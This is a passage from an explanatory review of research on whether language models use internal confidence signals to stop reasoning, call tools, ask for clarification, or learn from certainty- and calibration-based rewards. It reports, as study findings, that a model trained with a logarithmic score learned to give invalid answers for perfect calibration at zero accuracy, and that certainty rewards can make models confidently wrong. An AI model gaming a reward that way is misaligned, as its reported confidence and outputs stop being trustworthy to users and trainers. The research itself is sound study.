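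The researchers then used software to cut off a smaller model's reasoning as soon as the probe's estimate passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used about 24 percent fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 88.6 to 88.2 percent. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19 percent fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was up to 5 percentage points less accurate for the same number of tokens.

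Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information. The experiment shows that the models don't use it to save tokens. But training gives a model no incentive to save tokens unless it penalizes their use, just as it gives no incentive to abstain unless it penalizes wrong answers. The signal could still affect something else, such as the model's final answer.

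Software can also use confidence to choose between attempts. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, had models attempt each problem many times and vote on the answer. At each token i, they measured confidence from the probabilities P of the k most likely tokens:

C_i = −(1/k) Σ log P_i(j)

Despite the minus sign, C rises as the alternatives to the top token become very improbable. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a C of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31.

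They averaged C over stretches of about 2,000 tokens, because an average over a whole attempt can hide a weak step. One version of the software kept only the 10 percent of attempts with the most confident endings. This raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 97.0 to 99.9 percent on one mathematics competition, but lowered it from 92.9 to 88.9 percent on another. Filtering helps only when the most confident attempts are right more often than the rest. Another version abandoned an attempt as soon as its confidence fell below a threshold, which reduced the number of tokens by up to 85 percent.

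In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) come closer to finding a stopping signal that the model itself uses. Their software extended several partial attempts at once and kept those with the highest average log-probability. On 100 mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 84 to 92 percent and shortened its responses from about 3,400 to 2,600 tokens. In the surviving attempts, the token that ends the reasoning usually ranked first among the candidates as soon as it appeared, so the model favored stopping at those points. However, ordinary sampling rarely reached them, and the software still determined which attempts survived.

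### Whether models stop by themselves

To test whether a model itself uses its confidence signal, researchers have to change the signal and let the model run without a stopping rule. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues did this. Each time a model proposed an answer, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then built a steering vector from the difference in the model's activity between high and low ratings.

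Adding this vector after a proposed answer made the model less likely to continue with a word such as "Wait" or "But". Steering toward high confidence for the rest of the attempt shortened it by an average of 1,323 tokens and removed about four further proposals. Steering toward low confidence added 2,511 tokens and about five proposals. Accuracy changed little at the chosen steering strengths.

The researchers also built a vector from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. That vector changed how often the model reconsidered but had little effect on its stated confidence, whereas the confidence vector changed both. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, so the confidence vector is not just a stop signal. The first abstention experiments in Gemma lacked this kind of separation.

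Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues caution that this direction may normally affect a model less strongly than it does under steering. Without steering, activity along it correlated with whether the model stopped in two of the three models (0.49 and 0.64), but not in the third. Models also sometimes stopped after writing that they had spent too long on a problem, so high confidence isn't the only thing that ends an attempt.

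Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a similar signal in Qwen3-8B using a different method. They used conversations in which a model had to guess a hidden rule for editing paragraphs, such as "include a dash", and received +1 or −1 after each try. They subtracted the model's activity before it satisfied the rule from its activity afterward, and called the resulting direction the value axis. On competition mathematics, activity along this axis dropped just before the model changed course. Steering the model upward along the axis made it more likely to say that its partial solution would succeed and less likely to change course. It also made the model write fewer comments in code.

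These effects fit confidence better than expected reward, which should have made the model check its work more.

The result doesn't seem to hold in every model. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) rebuilt the value axis in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, and steering along it had no effect on the length of the reasoning. Steering along a different direction, which they built by comparing activity before and after the model settled on the correct answer, had a strong effect. They acknowledge that this comparison also separates late reasoning from early reasoning, so the direction may represent something closer to "near the end" than "probably right".

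Stopping at the right time could improve the same model's accuracy considerably. On the development problems, reasoning past the best stopping point turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 21 percent of problems and corrected a wrong one on only 5 percent. Jayabahu and Adeleke used just 24 problems to train the model's earlier layers to produce the stopping signal once the model could already give the right answer. They left the later layers unchanged. On five other sets of problems, the model then reasoned about 24 percent less with similar accuracy and no outside software. The later layers already responded to the signal before this training, so the training taught the earlier layers when to produce it.

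Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, got a similar result without training models to stop at all. They interrupted a model's reasoning at various points, had it give a trial answer, and computed a confidence score from the probabilities of the answer's n tokens:

c = exp[ (1/n) Σ log p_i ]

An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score 0.6. The researchers then trained the model to state this score as a percentage, without rewarding shorter reasoning. Afterwards, four models used 10 to 19 percent fewer tokens on average with about the same accuracy, even though they were no longer asked for their confidence.

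Shuffling the confidence percentages between training examples eliminated the savings in both models tested. The models therefore had to learn which states deserved high confidence, and further training alone wasn't enough. In one model, training on progress through the reasoning also saved 7 percent, compared with 12 percent for training on confidence, so learning to track progress may explain some of the effect in that model. The evidence that something inside the model uses the confidence estimate would be stronger if changing the estimate in a running model also changed when it stopped.

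Even a model with its own consumer may use its confidence signal poorly. Before this training, one of the models wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after its confidence score first reached 0.95. But a simple threshold imposed from outside can work even less well. A rule that stopped the same model when it was confident cut its accuracy on a coding test from 44.2 to 17.4 percent.

### When models search or ask

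A model can look for information by calling a tool, such as a search engine or calculator, or by asking the user. To judge whether it does so at the right times, researchers need to know what it could have answered alone. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four models each question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as needed if the model failed at least once. They then offered a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. The next table shows how often each model called the tool, based on their counts.

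| Model | Task | Called when needed | Called when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | Arithmetic | 30% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 26% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arithmetic | 25% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | Facts | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | Facts | 40% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Facts | 26% | 17% |

In seven of the eight cases, the model called the tool more often when it needed the tool, but the link is weak. Between 27 and 54 percent of decisions were wrong on arithmetic, and between 31 and 42 percent on facts. Some of the missed calls may have been reasonable, because the definition of need is strict. A model that answers a question correctly 95 percent of the time still has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least once in ten tries, which counts as needing the tool.

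The researchers could often decode from a model's activity whether it needed the tool, and they attribute most of the wrong decisions to a gap between knowing and doing. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because they measured what the model "knew" with a probe trained to predict the actual need. If such a probe works well, most errors will appear to arise after the model knows whether it needs the tool, even if the model can't use anything like the probe's estimate.

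They also found that the directions for needing a tool and for calling one were nearly perpendicular in the last layers, just before the model wrote its first token. Activity along the direction for needing a tool therefore had little direct effect on the call in those layers, though it could have influenced the decision in earlier ones.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 18 kinds of task and six models. Without instructions about how often to use tools, the models called them far too often. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Before a model began to write, a linear probe could predict whether the model would fail without a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Hard tasks contained huge numbers or invented names, so the probe could have detected those rather than anything like confidence. But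 it also worked among tasks of the same difficulty level, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.96.

In both studies, outside software made better use of the signal. Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, which said either that the model needed a tool or that it could solve the task directly. This reduced tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by only 1.7 percent. When Cheng, Fan and colleagues let their probe force or block the call, Qwen3-8B's wrong decisions on arithmetic fell from 42 to 9 percent. These experiments show that the signal is usable. To show that a model itself uses the signal, researchers would have to raise the model's confidence by steering and see whether it searched less often.

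Something simpler than confidence may normally control the decision to call a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a vector that controls whether a model calls a tool, and the same vector works across tools and subjects. The instructions that describe the tools make the model tend to call them, and the meaning of the user's request can suppress that tendency. This is like the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which a familiar name could switch off. In both cases, the model could respond to the kind of question without estimating its chance of answering correctly.

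Two more findings suggest that confidence has little control over searching. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports no consistent relation between models' existing knowledge and how often they call tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per question even when it could answer without them. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that models given the price of each call and their remaining budget did not reliably search less as the price rose. People and apes, by contrast, looked less often when looking took more effort.

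Some commercial models do better. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) compared questions that models could answer from memory at least 98.5 percent of the time with questions that mostly required a search. Claude Haiku and Mistral searched more often on the second kind, but missed many of them. When GPT-5 mini and Grok searched on those questions, they were right 84 to 86 percent of the time and still abstained on about 12 percent. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that searching improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models less likely to decline unanswerable ones.

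Evidence on whether models ask the user for clarification when they are less confident is similarly mixed. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models had to identify the object a description referred to. GPT-5-mini asked for clarification on 6 percent of easy items and 17 percent of harder ones, while how often Qwen-72B asked was unrelated to difficulty. The models were only slightly less confident on the items they asked about, and people's answers did not improve the models' choices.

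*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that three models, told by a person where to place pieces, held back more often when their own stated beliefs were spread over more possibilities. Like people, models can differ a great deal in how readily they act on doubt. GPT-5 asked for clarification on 24 percent of turns with text, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.5, the newest of the three, and 2 percent for GPT-4.1.

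### Training on certainty

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the answer is correct, but *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) replaces it with the model's own certainty. The method, called Intuitor, compares the model's probabilities p_i for each of N tokens with a uniform distribution U, which gives every possible token the same probability:

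u = (1/N) Σ KL(U ‖ p_i)

KL measures the difference between two distributions. With only two possible tokens, it is 0 when their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, 0.51 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.61 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average certainty more likely. This is close to the confidence prediction error, δ_c = c − c̄, that seemed to explain how people improved at judging tilted patches without feedback. The main difference is that the average comes from other attempts at the same question instead of past trials.

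Like the people in that experiment, models can improve this way only if their confident answers tend to be right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows mathematically that certainty rewards strengthen what a model already favors. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.4, and each round of training squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The right answer rises to 0.69 after one round and 0.84 after two. A wrong answer that started at 0.6 would rise by the same amount.

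At first the method can work about as well as training on correct answers, at least for models not previously trained to follow instructions. But performance later falls below the starting level, according to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), which describes results from *No Free Lunch* (2025). In an extreme case reported in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), two small models kept growing more certain while their accuracy on a mathematics test fell to zero. Another survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), notes that models trained to reduce their uncertainty can become overconfident and leave out the words that connect steps of reasoning. Because the training rewards certainty itself, it favors anything that makes a model more certain, even if it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

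### Training on calibration

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) avoids this problem by rewarding a model for accurate confidence as well as correct answers. The model states its confidence q along with its answer. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a forecast. A wrong answer earns −0.90 if the model's confidence was 0.95, and −0.36 if it was 0.6. A model with a probability p of being right earns the most on average by reporting q = p, which gives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also earns more on average by giving the answer most likely to be right.

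A logarithmic score also favors honest confidence, but it penalizes uncertainty much more heavily than the Brier score. If a model is right 34 percent of the time and reports 34 percent confidence, its average reward is 0.12 with the Brier score and about −0.30 with the logarithmic one. Under the logarithmic score, it would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. In a small prediction task, the model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34 percent of the time and well calibrated.

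In this method, the training software uses the model's stated confidence to adjust the weights. The software is therefore a consumer of that confidence during training, but this doesn't give the trained model a consumer of its own. A well-calibrated model might report a confidence of 0.2 and still act on its answer exactly as it would at 0.9.

### Why this differs from dopamine

An animal's dopamine signal changes connections in the same brain that produces it, and continues to do so throughout the animal's life. A language model's weights normally stay the same after release. The model can still compute probabilities from which someone could calculate its certainty, but no training process uses them to change the weights.

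Most training also lacks the reward prediction that makes dopamine depend on confidence. Suppose a model gets a question right in 60 percent of its attempts, and each correct answer earns 1 point. The software subtracts the average reward, 0.6, so each correct attempt gets a credit of 0.4 before any rescaling. That equals the prediction error of a fully trained animal rewarded after a choice it made with 0.6 confidence. But the software subtracts the same 0.6 from every attempt, including one that the model was almost sure about. This average works like a stored average payoff for each stimulus, which couldn't explain the dopamine recordings.

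*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) describes two small sets of units inside language models, which it calls "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". The activity of value neurons predicts whether the model will reach a correct answer, and the activity of dopamine neurons predicts how much each paragraph of reasoning raises or lowers the chance of a correct answer. Turning off 1 percent of the units in a single layer, chosen for their value signal, reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 75 to 20 percent on average, while turning off random units had almost no effect.

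The "dopamine" units resemble dopamine neurons less than their name suggests. They carry something like a prediction error, but the model's weights don't change while it answers, so the error doesn't train the model and could at most affect the rest of the current answer. Turning off the value units ruins the model's answers, whereas silencing the orbitofrontal cortex left the rats' choices intact, so the value units may be part of the reasoning itself. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and note that the chosen units may overlap with those that are unusually active in general.

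Training can still leave a lasting effect on a confidence signal. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", and that word then tended to raise activity along the value axis. When told to use the word in variable names, these models wrote code with fewer comments, as they did after upward steering, even though the word is no evidence that the code works. Training had changed what activates the signal, but the signal still affected the code in the same way.

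The contrast with animals would also be smaller if models kept learning during use. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes an existing method that trains a model on the test problems themselves, treating the majority answer among its attempts as correct. If a deployed model did this continually, agreement among its answers would affect its later behavior much as confidence does in people who learn without feedback, and could likewise strengthen mistakes.

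### Whether outside software counts as part of the system

There is a reasonable case for counting the software as part of the system. In animals, the consumer of a signal is often a different part of the brain from the one that carries it, so being separate from the model can't disqualify the software. A language model also needs outside software to pick each token. If that program counts as part of the system, it is hard to say why a program that reads the same probabilities and ends the reasoning doesn't. People also use the whole product, so when a filter discards doubtful attempts, the answer they receive depends on confidence.

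The stopping experiments partly support this view. Using outside software that read a probe to stop one model saved 24 percent of its tokens, and training a stopping signal into another model's weights saved about the same. Someone who saw only the answers might not be able to tell which kind of system produced them.

The case against counting outside software that reads a signal as the model's own is that someone can remove the software without changing the model, just as a researcher could unplug the decoder from the monkey. If such software counted, a model that ran with a company's stopping rule in the morning and without one in the afternoon could lose a confidence state with no change to its weights or activity. Anyone could also make a decodable signal count by writing a short program that uses it, so requiring that something use the signal would add almost nothing to requiring that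 it be decodable.

Both arguments can be right if it is clear which system each one is about. A model together with a probe and a stopping rule can use confidence to limit its effort, even if the model alone can't. This is useful to know about a product, but it doesn't explain what the model does when it runs without the rule.

A larger system built around a language model may also fail to use its confidence signals. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) examines systems in which one component searches the web and passes its answer to another. The first component may have a signal of uncertainty about whether it searched for the right thing or whether the results were reliable, but the second may receive only the answer. The second component then can't take that uncertainty into account when it acts.
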